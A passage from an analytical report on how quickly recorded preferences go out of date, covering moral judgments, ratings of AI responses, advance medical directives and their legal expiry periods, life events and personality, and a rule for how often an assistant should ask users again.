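The researchers next trained a neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 0.16 higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. This gap mainly reflects how hard inconsistent people are to predict at all. It doesn't measure how a record of choices loses accuracy over time, because the researchers didn't test whether the network could predict later choices from earlier ones.

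In all four groups, a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled choices made more errors than the personal networks. Individual data added little in *PRISM-X*, so personal records may matter more for moral trade-offs than for the style of a conversation. But the two studies used very different models, and GPT-2 is old and small.

To measure ageing, Keswani and colleagues trained a network on one session and tested it on later sessions. For people who were unsteady on both measures, errors increased significantly with the number of choices since training in three of the four comparisons. When the network was trained on the first session, the researchers' estimates imply that the error rate for this group rose from about 27% to 31% over the next 240 choices, or roughly eight days, while the rate for the steadiest group rose from about 15% to 17%. But when it was trained on the second session,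 errors rose faster for the steadiest people than for the least steady.

Eight days is too short a period to estimate a half-life. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so only a model's accuracy above 50% is useful. For the least steady group, this useful accuracy fell from 23 percentage points to 19. At a constant rate of decay, it would halve in about a month. But Keswani and colleagues fitted a curve in which every doubling of the number of choices adds the same amount of error. On that curve, it would take more than ten years to halve if people kept making choices at the same pace.

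Boredom may explain some of the rise in errors, since someone judging a 300th pair of patients may answer less carefully even if their priorities haven't changed. Testing each network on earlier sessions as well would help distinguish boredom from changed priorities, because boredom should make only the later answers harder to predict.

### Reflection or noise?

When someone's moral choices change, an AI could follow the earlier ones, the later ones or a mixture. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right option depends on why the choices changed. People who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what they care about, which would make their later choices the better record. Or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, which would make the earlier choices better. People whose priorities kept shifting may not have formed a view yet, or may prefer to think about each patient afresh.

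These data can't settle the question because they record what people chose, not why. Boerstler and colleagues add indifference as another possibility. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick different ones on different days without changing their mind.

Weak evidence suggests that the simpler decisions were shortcuts. People who finished all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them, and those with steady answers apparently named more features than their choices reflected. If they had concluded that one feature should dominate, they would presumably have said so. But the difference between people with steady and unsteady answers was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared rankings of the features or written descriptions of people's strategies. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients,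 and doctors who make such decisions might be steadier.

### Ratings of AI responses

Judgments about an AI's responses seem no steadier than moral judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the other comparisons may not have been reversals, because people could also rate the two responses about the same.

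Much of this inconsistency appears even without a delay, as when people rate the same film trailer twice. In *PRISM-X*, people ranked their highest-rated model first in only 68.8% of trials, although they gave both answers in the same sitting. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the original PRISM data for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. In 20% of 683 pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello".

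Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these large differences, all between scores for identical exchanges. They attributed 57% to people having no real preference and 32% to people making up a preference on the spot. They inferred these causes from the exchanges and the scores, so the percentages are rough. If they are broadly right, a good part of the apparent change in old ratings comes from people having had no settled preference when they gave them.

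Pooling many people's ratings may not remove the problem. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

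Other ratings change for good reason, as users learn whether the advice they rated was sound. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people for two weeks. Participants rated their conversations with an AI straight away and rated 71 of them again after a related event, such as booking a trip they had discussed. Most changes in trust ratings were downward, and participants attributed them to checking the information or looking at other options. Such a rating could go out of date in an hour or a year, depending on how soon the user can judge the advice.

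First impressions can also fade across a whole group. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. At first, they rated versions that behaved like a friend 11 points out of 100 more engaging than more distant versions. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, while ratings of helpfulness stayed stable. A developer who trained a model only on first conversations would overestimate how much people keep enjoying a friendly manner.

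Using an AI may also change what people want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. But the researchers asked them immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last.

### Ranges for instructions and single judgments

For general instructions, the low end of the range is based on edits and the high end on agreement. The true half-life is more likely to be in the upper half of the range, since most people who edited their text still endorsed the old version. Like the half-life of a plan, it isn't directly comparable with those of traits and values.

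The range for single judgments is based on how well a model trained on one session predicted the judgments of the least consistent people in the kidney study. The range is wide because eight days of data can't establish how accuracy changes over time. In close cases, a judgment's age hardly matters because even a new one is unreliable.

| Record | Annual stability | Half-life | Time to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
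| General instructions to an AI | 0.71 to 0.96 | 2 to 15 years | 8 months to 5 years |
| Single judgments | Unknown | 1 month to over 10 years | 10 days or more |

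## How long do written wishes about medical care last?

An advance directive, or living will, is a fixed record of the treatments a person would want if they became too ill to decide or speak. Directives are already in everyday use, and doctors may act on one years after the person signed it, usually when nobody can ask them again. People who have a directive and aren't close to death report steady wishes, with a half-life of roughly 12 to 35 years. Seriously ill patients often give different answers within months, though much of that may be wavering rather than lasting change.

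### Two reviews that seem to disagree

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with enough data to show how often people kept the same wishes. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences were stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients and concluded that such wishes are unstable. In 10 of these studies, more than half of the patients changed a goal or preference at least once.

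The 70% in the first review is weaker evidence of stable wishes than it seems. If 80% of a group refuse a treatment each time they are asked, 68% would give the same answer twice even if their two answers were unrelated. The studies also differed so much in their questions and in the time between them that Auriemma and colleagues didn't calculate an average.

The second review has the opposite problem. It counts a patient as unstable after a single change, and a patient who answers seven times has more chances to give an odd answer than one who answers twice. Suppose nobody ever changes their mind, but everyone departs from their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time, a rate within the range for the kidney choices described earlier.

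| Times asked | Patients who seem to change at least once (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 52% |

The share of patients who change their wishes rises by about 7 percentage points with each extra question. Murali and colleagues found the same 7-point increase when they compared the 15 best studies. They found no link between that share and the length of the study, although longer studies should find more change if the changes last.

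Wavering therefore probably explains much of the instability, but 15 studies are too few to be sure. The margin of error includes an extra 8 points of change with each year of follow-up. Change also seemed more common when the first questions were further apart, by 5 points a month, though that could be chance. Murali and colleagues read the results as a sign that wishes shift quickly, and they cite a study in which terminally ill patients' will to live fluctuated when researchers asked about it every 12 hours. If wishes mostly waver, a directive should draw on several conversations, just as a record of attitudes should draw on several answers.

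Reviewers can describe the same study very differently. Murali and colleagues say fewer than a quarter of the patients in a Canadian heart failure study changed their goals over six years. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* says the study found considerable shifts. Few people who need palliative care for heart failure live another six years, so the typical gap between records was presumably much shorter than that.

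### Six years with Dutch directive holders

In the largest long-term study, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) sent questionnaires every 18 months from 2005 to 2011 to 5,726 Dutch people who already had a directive. Most belonged to a right-to-die association. The rest belonged to a Christian patients' association, whose directive asks for proper care but rules out any action meant to end life.

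Each questionnaire from 2007 on asked whether people had been through a life event, such as an illness or a death in the family, and whether it had changed their end-of-life wishes. Every time, about 97% to 98% of those who had been through one said their wishes had stayed the same or become stronger. Among the right-to-die members, the average was 97.1%. If wishes keep changing at that rate, half of the records will still be accurate after 35 years.

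People altered their documents more often than they reported a change of mind. In each 18-month period, 6% to 10% of the right-to-die members who had been through a life event changed a directive or added a new one. The average of 8.3% gives a half-life of 12 years, if every alteration means the old text was out of date and different people make the alterations each time. PRISM participants also altered their instructions for an AI more often than they reported a change of mind.

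The 35-year figure is probably too long. The researchers asked people whether their wishes had changed, and people may not notice a gradual change. Members of right-to-die groups also had more outspoken views than the general public. The study lost participants when they died, so it provides the least evidence about the final months, when doctors are most likely to need a directive.

### Refusals, illness and planning ahead

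Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. Part of this difference may arise because random errors make the rarer answer look less stable, even when everyone is equally consistent. Suppose that 80% of a group want to refuse a treatment, the rest want to accept it, and each person has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer at each interview. Of those who refuse at the first interview, 88% will refuse again at the second. Of those who accept at first, only 65% will accept again, because many of them wanted to refuse and gave the wrong answer the first time.

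The pattern also doesn't hold in every study. In one study of older people with leukaemia that Murali and colleagues include, patients who first wanted less intensive treatment were more likely to change their goals.

Serious illness seems to have mixed effects on how stable wishes are. In the 2014 review, hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients had more stable wishes than older adults without a serious illness. This may be because healthy people have to imagine the situation. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a review of studies of people with several illnesses, found that most would accept treatments such as resuscitation or a ventilator in their present health, but fewer would if they were terminally ill or dependent on others. Someone who would accept a ventilator now but refuse one if terminally ill hasn't changed her mind, but a directive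 that records only "no ventilator" omits the circumstances in which she would refuse it.

But events during an illness can also change people's wishes. In the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Those who felt hopeless tended to shift towards preferring comfort over a longer life, and in one study those who misunderstood their prognosis tended to shift towards aggressive treatment. Auriemma and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in wishes.

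Some wishes are also more stable than others in the same patients. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* asked 82 frail older people three times over 24 weeks how important six aims of care were to them. Only 61% were consistent about extending life, compared with at least 80% for each of the other aims, such as being comfortable and staying independent. Yet the share who rated extending life as important changed little, from 43% at the start to 39% at the end.

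People who had planned their care in advance had more stable wishes in the 2014 review. Planning may help people make up their minds, or people with firm views may be more likely to plan. Randomised trials can separate these explanations, and they favour the second. Four trials in the 2025 review looked at this question, and none found that planning, or the type of planning, made a significant difference to how often patients changed their wishes. A written directive is therefore a sign that its author's wishes are steady, but persuading an undecided patient to sign one probably won't make their wishes last longer.

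Most of this evidence comes from a narrow group. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of research on the last year of life, notes that most studies covered white older adults living at home in North America or Europe.

### Directives with an expiry date

Legislators in Austria, Portugal and France have set different rules on how old a directive can be before doctors may disregard it, and two of the three countries have since changed their rules.

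When Austria introduced binding directives in 2006, it limited them to five years. The government's explanatory notes (Austrian Parliament, *1299 der Beilagen XXII. GP*) justify the limit on the grounds that medicine keeps advancing and a patient's attitude to a treatment may change. The notes add that people can foresee developments in medicine and in their illness reasonably well over five years, and that having to renew a directive makes them think again. A draft in the Parliament's consultation file had set the limit at three years.

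The limit has been eight years since January 2019, according to JUSLINE's *§ 7 PatVG Erneuerung*, an online copy of the rule. Patients can choose a shorter period. The Austrian Parliament's notes to this reform, *337 der Beilagen XXVI. GP*, report that only 4.1% of people had a directive, partly because of the cost. One deputy who had drawn up directives as part of their work complained in parliament that people had to redo the whole document, at full expense, every five years. The argument for eight years was therefore mainly about convenience and had little to do with how long wishes last.

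In Portugal, a directive lasts five years and can be renewed, under the Assembleia da República's *Lei n.º 25/2012* (2012). The national ethics council, CNECV, held instead that directives shouldn't expire, but recommended that people update theirs every five years.

A 2005 French law made directives valid for three years, renewable, and a 2016 law removed the limit. The French deputy Cécile Duflot called the old limit very off-putting in *Question écrite n° 103897*, a question to the health minister. Others favored a limit. Schwartzenberg, Claireaux and Orliac (2015) proposed renewal every three years in *Amendement n° AS2*, which parliament rejected. Son-Forget (2021) warned in *Amendement n° 2997* that doctors might apply directives that no longer had any connection with the present. France now relies on reminders. According to Vivalto Santé (2024), a hospital group, people who store a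 directive in the national register regularly receive a notice that it exists.

The next table applies the two rates from the Dutch right-to-die members to each legal period.

| Law | Period | Wishes unchanged at the end (calculated) | Document unaltered at the end (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2005 to 2016 | 3 years | 94% | 84% |
| Portugal, since 2012; Austria, 2006 to 2019 | 5 years | 91% | 75% |
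| Austria, since 2019 | 8 years | 85% | 63% |
| France, since 2016 | No limit | Depends on age | Depends on age |

Even eight years is defensible for people like these. But each country applies the same standard period to a healthy 40-year-old and to someone who has just learned that she has advanced cancer, for whom three years is far too long.

Expiry may also leave a person who forgets to renew with no valid record, which is usually worse than having an old one. Portuguese law requires the registry to warn people before their directive expires. USI Faial (2023), a public health service in the Azores, says the registry does so by email or text message, but The Portugal Post's *Portugal's Living Will Gap* (2026) reports that no automatic reminders go out. Austria reduces the problem by treating an expired directive as evidence of what the patient wanted, even though it no longer binds the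 doctor.

All three countries also let doctors set aside a directive that doesn't fit the situation, however new it is. In Portugal, doctors must not follow a directive if medical progress has clearly overtaken it or if the circumstances differ from those the patient foresaw. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people who had registered a refusal of ventilation with a hopeless decline in mind faced an acute infection from which they might recover. Portugal's medical association, the Ordem dos Médicos, advised that a patient's chosen representative could interpret the directive as allowing ventilation as long as the illness wasn't irreversible. ARS Normandie's *Les directives anticipées*, a French official factsheet, describes a similar exception for directives that seem inappropriate or don't match the medical situation.

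### When an accurate record may not bind

In Austria and Portugal, a directive cannot expire after the patient loses the ability to decide. If a Portuguese woman develops dementia four years after signing, her directive stays valid for the rest of her life, even if she lives another 15 years. This makes sense if the limit exists to prompt people to renew, since she no longer can. But it means the oldest directives in use belong to the patients who may have changed most.

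Retesting people's preferences can't settle whether those directives should still bind, because that is a moral question. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered a woman with dementia who enjoys her days but who once asked doctors not to treat any other serious illness she developed. He argued that doctors should respect her earlier wish because it expressed her considered view of what made her life good, and she can no longer form such a view. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that people can't know in advance what life with dementia will be like for them, and that doctors should give priority to the patient's current interests.

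Dworkin and Dresser could agree on every fact about how the patient's wishes had changed and still disagree about whether to follow her directive. Dworkin would follow it even though it no longer matches what she seems to want, and Dresser might set it aside even if she had signed it last month. A half-life measures how likely a record is to match someone's present wishes, which doesn't settle whether the record or the present wishes should count when they differ.

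Under Austrian law, a directive remains binding after the person who wrote it loses the capacity to decide, but that person can still revoke it in that state, for instance by tearing it up. According to the 2006 notes, caution is justified because nobody, including the patient, can predict how a severe illness will change a person.

### Ranges for treatment wishes

As with instructions to an AI, annual stability here is the share of records that stay accurate from one year to the next. For directive holders, one end of the range comes from how often the Dutch right-to-die members altered their documents, and the other from how often they reported a change of mind. The figures for frail patients are minimums because they count every inconsistent answer over 24 weeks as a lasting change, and some patients were surely only wavering.

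| Record | Annual stability | Half-life | Time to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment wishes, directive holders | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12 to 35 years | 4 to 11 years |
| Importance of extending life, frail older people | 0.34 or more | 8 months or more | 11 weeks or more |
| Other aims of care, frail older people | 0.62 or more | 17 months or more | 6 months or more |

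## When do average rates mislead about a particular person or period?

A half-life, like a legal expiry date for directives, is the same for everyone. It describes a group of people during the years they were studied, but an assistant has to judge whether one user's record is right today. The average misleads most when a few people account for most of the change, or when a whole society changes its mind together. Births, job losses and bereavements change personality traits and political attitudes very little on average, so they are weaker reasons to distrust an old record than they seem.

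### Few people changing a lot, or many changing a little

Suppose 90% of an assistant's users never change their view of how much a career matters, while the other 10% adopt views within five years that are unrelated to their old ones. True stability over five years is then 0.9, the same as if every user had drifted a little, typically by 0.45 standard deviations.

| | Everyone drifts | 90% never change, 10% change completely |
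|---|---|---|
| True stability after 5 years | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True stability after 33 years | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Records exactly right after 5 years | Almost none | 90% |
| Records wrong by more than one standard deviation after 5 years | 2.5% | 5% |
| The same after 33 years | 32% | 5% |

A researcher who had only the five-year figure and assumed a constant rate would report a half-life of 33 years for both groups. That half-life describes nobody in the second group, because nine records in ten never go out of date and the rest last less than five years.

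Real change is less extreme than this but still uneven. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, fitted a trend to each person's answers on 40 measures of political attitudes, using four long panels from Germany, Switzerland and Britain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median person moved by 0.14. A third of the trends exceeded 0.25, and nearly a tenth exceeded 0.50. Some of the large movements are probably noise, as in other studies that fit trends to a few answers.

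It is hard to count how many people changed, because measurement error can hide real changes. Abbiati and Cerutti (2023), in *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?*, tested 244 Swiss medical students at the start and end of a six-year course. Between 74% and 96% showed no reliable change, depending on the trait. A change counts as reliable only if it is too large to blame on measurement error. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8, a score has to move by more than 1.2 standard deviations to qualify, so many students in the unchanged group could have changed a good deal.

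*Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes* uses eight panels with 90,934 people to test whether psychological, demographic and other characteristics predict who changes more after a life event. Age and life satisfaction helped predict this in several panels, but the typical predictor explained only 0.16% of the variation. An assistant therefore can't tell from a profile who will change more, and would have to notice the change from what people say and do.

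### Do life events make a record out of date?

*Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how life events affect personality. It combined data from seven panels, with 196,256 people in total, and compared each person's scores around an event with the same person's scores at other times, after allowing for the usual effects of age. The table gives the largest statistically significant change in any Big Five trait within two years of each event, in standard deviations, with life satisfaction for comparison.

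| Event | Largest change in a trait | Life satisfaction in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Birth of a child | Openness, −0.09 in the year after | +0.16 |
| Unemployment | Emotional stability, −0.06 in the year before | −0.15 |
| Death of a partner | Emotional stability, −0.11 in the year before | −0.47 |
| Starting a job | Conscientiousness, +0.05 in the year after | +0.02 |
| Retirement | None | None |

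Statistically significant effects of life events on personality traits averaged 0.05 standard deviations. Most of the effects tested were not significant, so the typical effect is smaller. Widowed people become much less happy, but a record of their personality stays about as accurate as anyone else's.

Even these small effects are hard to reproduce. *Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) pooled 44 studies and found small effects, larger for work than for love. Haehner and colleagues based their predictions on that meta-analysis, but overall their results didn't match. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (Oeltjen and Kandler, 2026) compared four reviews of the subject, including these two, and no single effect appeared in all four.

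An average change near zero could hide large changes in opposite directions. For example, if parenthood makes some people more anxious and others calmer, parents should differ more from one another after the birth. Jackson and Beck (2021), in *Personality development beyond the mean*, looked for such increases in differences among 16,368 members of the German panel and found little sign of them for most events. They also found little effect on the order of traits within a person. Mental health events were the exception, and people differed more from one another on all five traits afterward. An assistant should probably be more cautious about an old profile after a mental illness than after a wedding.

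Major life events also have little effect on political attitudes. Lersch found slow drift in long panels but did not test its causes. Keskintürk tested six of the most likely causes: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. He compared people who went through each transition with similar people who had not yet done so. The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting a first job, however, moved some views on immigration by 0.08 to 0.10, mainly among people with little interest in politics.

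The evidence on values is weaker and suggests larger effects. In *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, Pop and David (2026) combined 35 studies and estimated that emigration changed values by about 0.2 standard deviations. War and terrorist attacks changed conservation values, such as security and tradition, by 0.94, though this figure comes from only three samples. But values changed by 0.28 to 0.46 with the passage of time alone, more than with emigration. Results also varied so much between studies that Pop and David advise against relying on the overall average.

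These estimates may also ignore the direction of change. All four groups of values have positive effects, even though conflicting values should move in opposite directions. If the calculation counted only the size of each change, random variation alone would produce an effect above zero. *The structure of intraindividual value change* gives better support for the role of events. Across four long-running studies, people who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more, and age mattered little once events were taken into account.

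### Dates or events?

For traits, an assistant would clearly do better to ask again after a fixed period than to wait until something important has happened. In the German panel, the true stability of neuroticism fell to 0.80 in four years, which implies a typical change of 0.63 standard deviations. The average shift before a partner's death was 0.11 standard deviations, which would account for only about 3% of the squared difference between a four-year-old record and the person's present score. An assistant that waited for a bereavement would miss nearly all of the change, because most of it happens to people whose lives look uneventful.

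The event rule is better for goals. A new baby may not change how open a user is to new experience, but it can end her plan to spend a year abroad. Values seem to fall in between, since both events and time alone change them.

A life event can also make a recent record of someone's preferences inaccurate. *Personal Life Events and the Stability of Preferences* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) linked official Dutch records of marriages, divorces and first children to the attitudes of 4,282 people towards risk, waiting and generosity. Almost all the effects appeared in people whose event had happened within the past year. New parents took more risks in one of two tasks with real money, while recently divorced people took fewer. People whose event was two or three years old showed no effect.

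Bokern and colleagues also describe a German study in which parents called themselves more cautious before the birth of their first child and for a few years afterwards, then returned to their earlier level. If an assistant asked a new father about investments and overwrote his earlier answer, it might replace an accurate record of his long-term preference with a record of a temporary one. It should keep both answers and check later which one still applies.

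### When a whole group moves

The medical students are a real example of the group shifts that retest correlations miss. Over six years, their rankings were about equally stable on extraversion (a correlation of 0.55) and agreeableness (0.50). But average extraversion rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, while average agreeableness rose by 0.72. The first-year figures would therefore still describe the group's extraversion fairly accurately but badly underestimate its agreeableness.

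The American answers about marijuana described earlier are a political example. In the simulation by Vaisey and Keskintürk that best matched them, a quarter of people moved 0.9 standard deviations towards legalisation within four years, which shifts the average by about 0.22 standard deviations. If that pace continued for ten years, the average would move by 0.56, enough to raise support from 40% to 62% if opinions follow a bell curve. Over the same ten years, an annual stability of 0.97 would lower true stability only to 0.74, so two people chosen at random would still rank in the same order on support for legalisation about three times in four.

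A developer using the old pooled record would get the majority view wrong, but could still rank people fairly well by their support for legalisation. The developer could poll a few hundred people and add the average shift to every stored answer, which would correct the pooled figure but few of the individual ones. If a quarter of people moved by 0.9 and the rest hardly moved, adding 0.22 to everyone's answer would be wrong for almost everybody.

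Sudden shocks can move a population faster, but some of the movement reverses. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* reviews earlier research on such shocks. During the 2006 war with Lebanon, young Israelis gave more weight to security, tradition and power, and less to pleasure and concern for others. Finnish adolescents valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then soon returned to their earlier level. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a similar effect in Poland. Two weeks into the first lockdown, adults cared more about security and about looking after others. After four weeks these increases were fading, though respect for rules was still higher.

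A gradual shift in opinion, such as the one on marijuana, is a reason to update a population snapshot. During a crisis it may be better to wait, because a survey taken in the second week of a lockdown could be less accurate six months later than one taken the year before the lockdown.

### How panels distort the rates

Panels lose members, which probably makes preferences look more stable than they are. People who move house, divorce or fall ill are harder to reach, and their preferences may also be changing faster. In the study by Oeltjen and Kandler, 2,405 people took part in the first round but only 623 took part in all three.

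Dropout from a panel could have a large effect on the estimated half-life. Suppose half of a panel leaves within ten years, and true stability over that time is 0.8 among those who stay and 0.6 among those who leave. Researchers can measure only the 0.8, which gives a half-life of 31 years if the rate of change is constant. Stability for the whole group would be 0.7, which gives a half-life of 19 years.

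Researchers often check for this bias by comparing the first answers of people who stayed with those of people who left. Abbiati and Cerutti found no significant differences in personality between the two groups. But the groups could still have changed at different speeds afterward, and nobody measured the leavers again. Losing members can occasionally bias the result the other way. If the people who stay are unusually alike, their correlations will be lower, because small changes are enough to reorder them.

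Asking the same questions each time also distorts the rates, in a direction that depends on why people give the same answers again. Suppose the true half-life is 34 years, the reliability is 0.6, and a researcher estimates the half-life by comparing the correlation between answers one year apart with the correlation between answers ten years apart.

| Why answers agree too closely | Effect on the correlations | Estimated half-life |
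|---|---|---|
| No such effect | None | 34 years |
| People remember last year's answers | One-year correlation rises by 0.05 | 24 years |
| People always read a question in their own odd way | Both correlations rise by 0.05 | 37 years |

Memory raises only the starting point, so the later fall looks steeper and the estimated half-life is too short. A lasting quirk, such as always taking "orderly" to mean "fussy", makes the estimate too long. In either case, a researcher who skips the comparison and treats every inconsistency as real change will get a longer half-life.

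Being asked may also change what people think. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people partly work out their preferences while answering, so the wording and the options affect the result. If yearly interviews lead panel members to form firmer opinions, people who aren't interviewed may change faster than the published rates suggest. The bias would matter less for an assistant that regularly asks its user the same questions, because its user would be in a similar position to a panel member.

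### People's forecasts of their own change

An assistant may not be able to replace panel averages by asking its user how long an answer will hold, because people seem to underestimate how much they will change. The best-known evidence is from Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. At every age, people believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from now on.

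Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, objected that the study relied on memories of past selves. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, so their forecasts could still be right. To settle this, researchers would have to record people's forecasts and test the same people ten years later.

Another objection is that researchers who compare predicted scores with remembered ones will find a gap of this kind even when everyone forecasts as well as possible. A woman who thinks she is equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less over the next ten years should predict her present score, the average of the two possibilities. Ten years later, she will be one point away from that score whichever way she moved.

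Later work has reproduced the pattern and offered a more charitable explanation. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, people aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing over the past ten years but expected no change in the next ten. Average openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age, so people may know how personality usually develops. But they can't tell from the average trend how they themselves will differ from it.

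Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on memory in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*. They asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between ages 15 and 90, and compared the answers with data from eight panels covering 166,971 people. Respondents expected the Big Five traits to change less than almost anything else on the list. In the panels, the average levels of these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more. But the question was about people in general, and someone can misjudge the population and still be right about themselves.

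This suggests that users who choose their own review dates will tend to choose late ones, especially for traits, although it doesn't affect how fast preferences change. A user's forecast is more useful when it concerns a known event, such as the end of a course or a planned move.

### Before and after AI assistants

Most of the long-run rates come from a time when people couldn't talk their opinions over with an AI. The American attitude data end in 2014, the German personality data in 2017 and the Dutch data on values in 2020. If AI use makes people change faster or slower, the old rates will be wrong for today's users even if researchers measured them perfectly.

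The moral-judgment experiment by Teng and colleagues, described at the start, suggests that the effect could be large. Two weeks after people talked to the chatbot, ratings that had started low were still higher by 19% of the scale. By comparison, Keskintürk's median person moved 14% of the scale over years of observation. This comparison overstates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot was instructed to persuade people and the low ratings were near the bottom of the scale, with plenty of room to rise. High ratings fell by only 6% of the scale. The experiment also doesn't show whether the change would last a year.

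Ordinary use may have weaker effects, and some of them fade. In the four-week British experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, the extra appeal of a friendly AI faded, so a preference recorded in the first week would have been partly out of date by the fourth.

AI use could also keep opinions from changing. Fraley and Roberts showed that steady surroundings slow the loss of stability, and an assistant that keeps acting on the same record is a steady part of its user's surroundings. Research that Kanwal and Tran review suggests one way this might happen. After choosing between two options, people often come to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when they had no strong preference beforehand. A user who accepts the curry her assistant suggests every Friday may become fonder of curry as a result. That research wasn't about AI assistants, so the size of any effect in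 daily use is a guess.

The next table shows how each possibility would affect a trait with an annual stability of 0.98, whose true stability now takes 11 years to fall to 0.8. The effect sizes are assumptions.

| What AI use does | Time to 0.8 for personal records | Records of a whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the rate at which people change, in scattered directions | 5.5 years | Little affected |
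| Moves everyone equally in one direction | 11 years | Out of date sooner |
| Shifts answers for a few weeks | 11 years, but answers given in those weeks are less accurate | Briefly wrong if the shifts share a direction |
| Halves the rate at which people change | 22 years | Little affected, unless it also slows a shared trend |

A shared shift in one direction is plausible, since a widely used model may give millions of people similar arguments.

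The closest thing to a long record from the AI period comes from Kirk and colleagues, who recontacted people after 22 months. Most still endorsed their old instructions, even though many more of them now used AI every day. This makes rapid turnover in what people want from an AI unlikely, but AI use may itself have helped keep their preferences stable. A panel that recorded how much each member used AI could test this by comparing heavy and light users with similar starting opinions. Heavy users' opinions would change faster if persuasion is the stronger influence, and more slowly if AI use mostly keeps opinions stable.

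## How often should preferences be asked for again?

How soon to ask again depends on how fast the preference changes, how burdensome asking is, and how much harm a mistake would do. For most preferences an assistant might record about an adult, the best interval is probably between a few months and a few years. The assistant should usually combine the new answer with the old ones instead of overwriting them. If the assistant can influence its user, asking often has another drawback, because the assistant may benefit from shaping the answers.

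### A rule for the interval

Suppose that each question costs c in effort, privacy and patience, and that acting on a completely worthless record would cost u a year. If true stability falls at a constant rate, a record loses about k of its value each year at first, where k = −ln s and s is the annual stability. If the assistant asks every T years, the average loss between questions is about kT/2 of the record's value, and the total yearly cost is about

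c/T + ukT/2

The first part falls as T grows and the second part rises. The total is lowest when they are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(uk))

This rule is this report's own calculation, though shops have long used a formula of the same form to decide how often to reorder stock. The rule assumes that harm grows with the square of the error in the record, and that a new answer is accurate. The next table gives c as the time a worthless record would take to do as much harm as asking one question.

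| Annual stability | Asking costs as much as 5 weeks of a worthless record (c/u = 0.1 year) | 4 days (0.01 year) | 9 hours (0.001 year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.1 years | 1 year | 4 months |
| 0.94 | 1.8 years | 7 months | 9 weeks |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The stakes matter as much as the rate of change, because the rule depends only on their product. Tripling the harm from a mistake shortens the interval by as much as a drop in annual stability from 0.98 to 0.94. Stakes probably vary more than rates do. A wrong guess about a song wastes a few seconds, while a wrong guess about risk tolerance could cost someone their savings, even if the two preferences change equally slowly.

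The interval can be approximate, because asking twice or half as often as the rule recommends raises the total cost by only 25%. Estimated half-lives for adults' life goals range from 12 to 33 years, but the best intervals for those two half-lives differ by a factor of only 1.7.

A long half-life can be a poor guide to when to ask again. The preference in the earlier example, with a permanent share of 0.7, has no half-life, but its stability falls quickly at first. With c/u at 0.1 year, the assistant should ask about it again after a little over a year and a half, about half the interval for a preference with an annual stability of 0.98, which has a half-life of 34 years.

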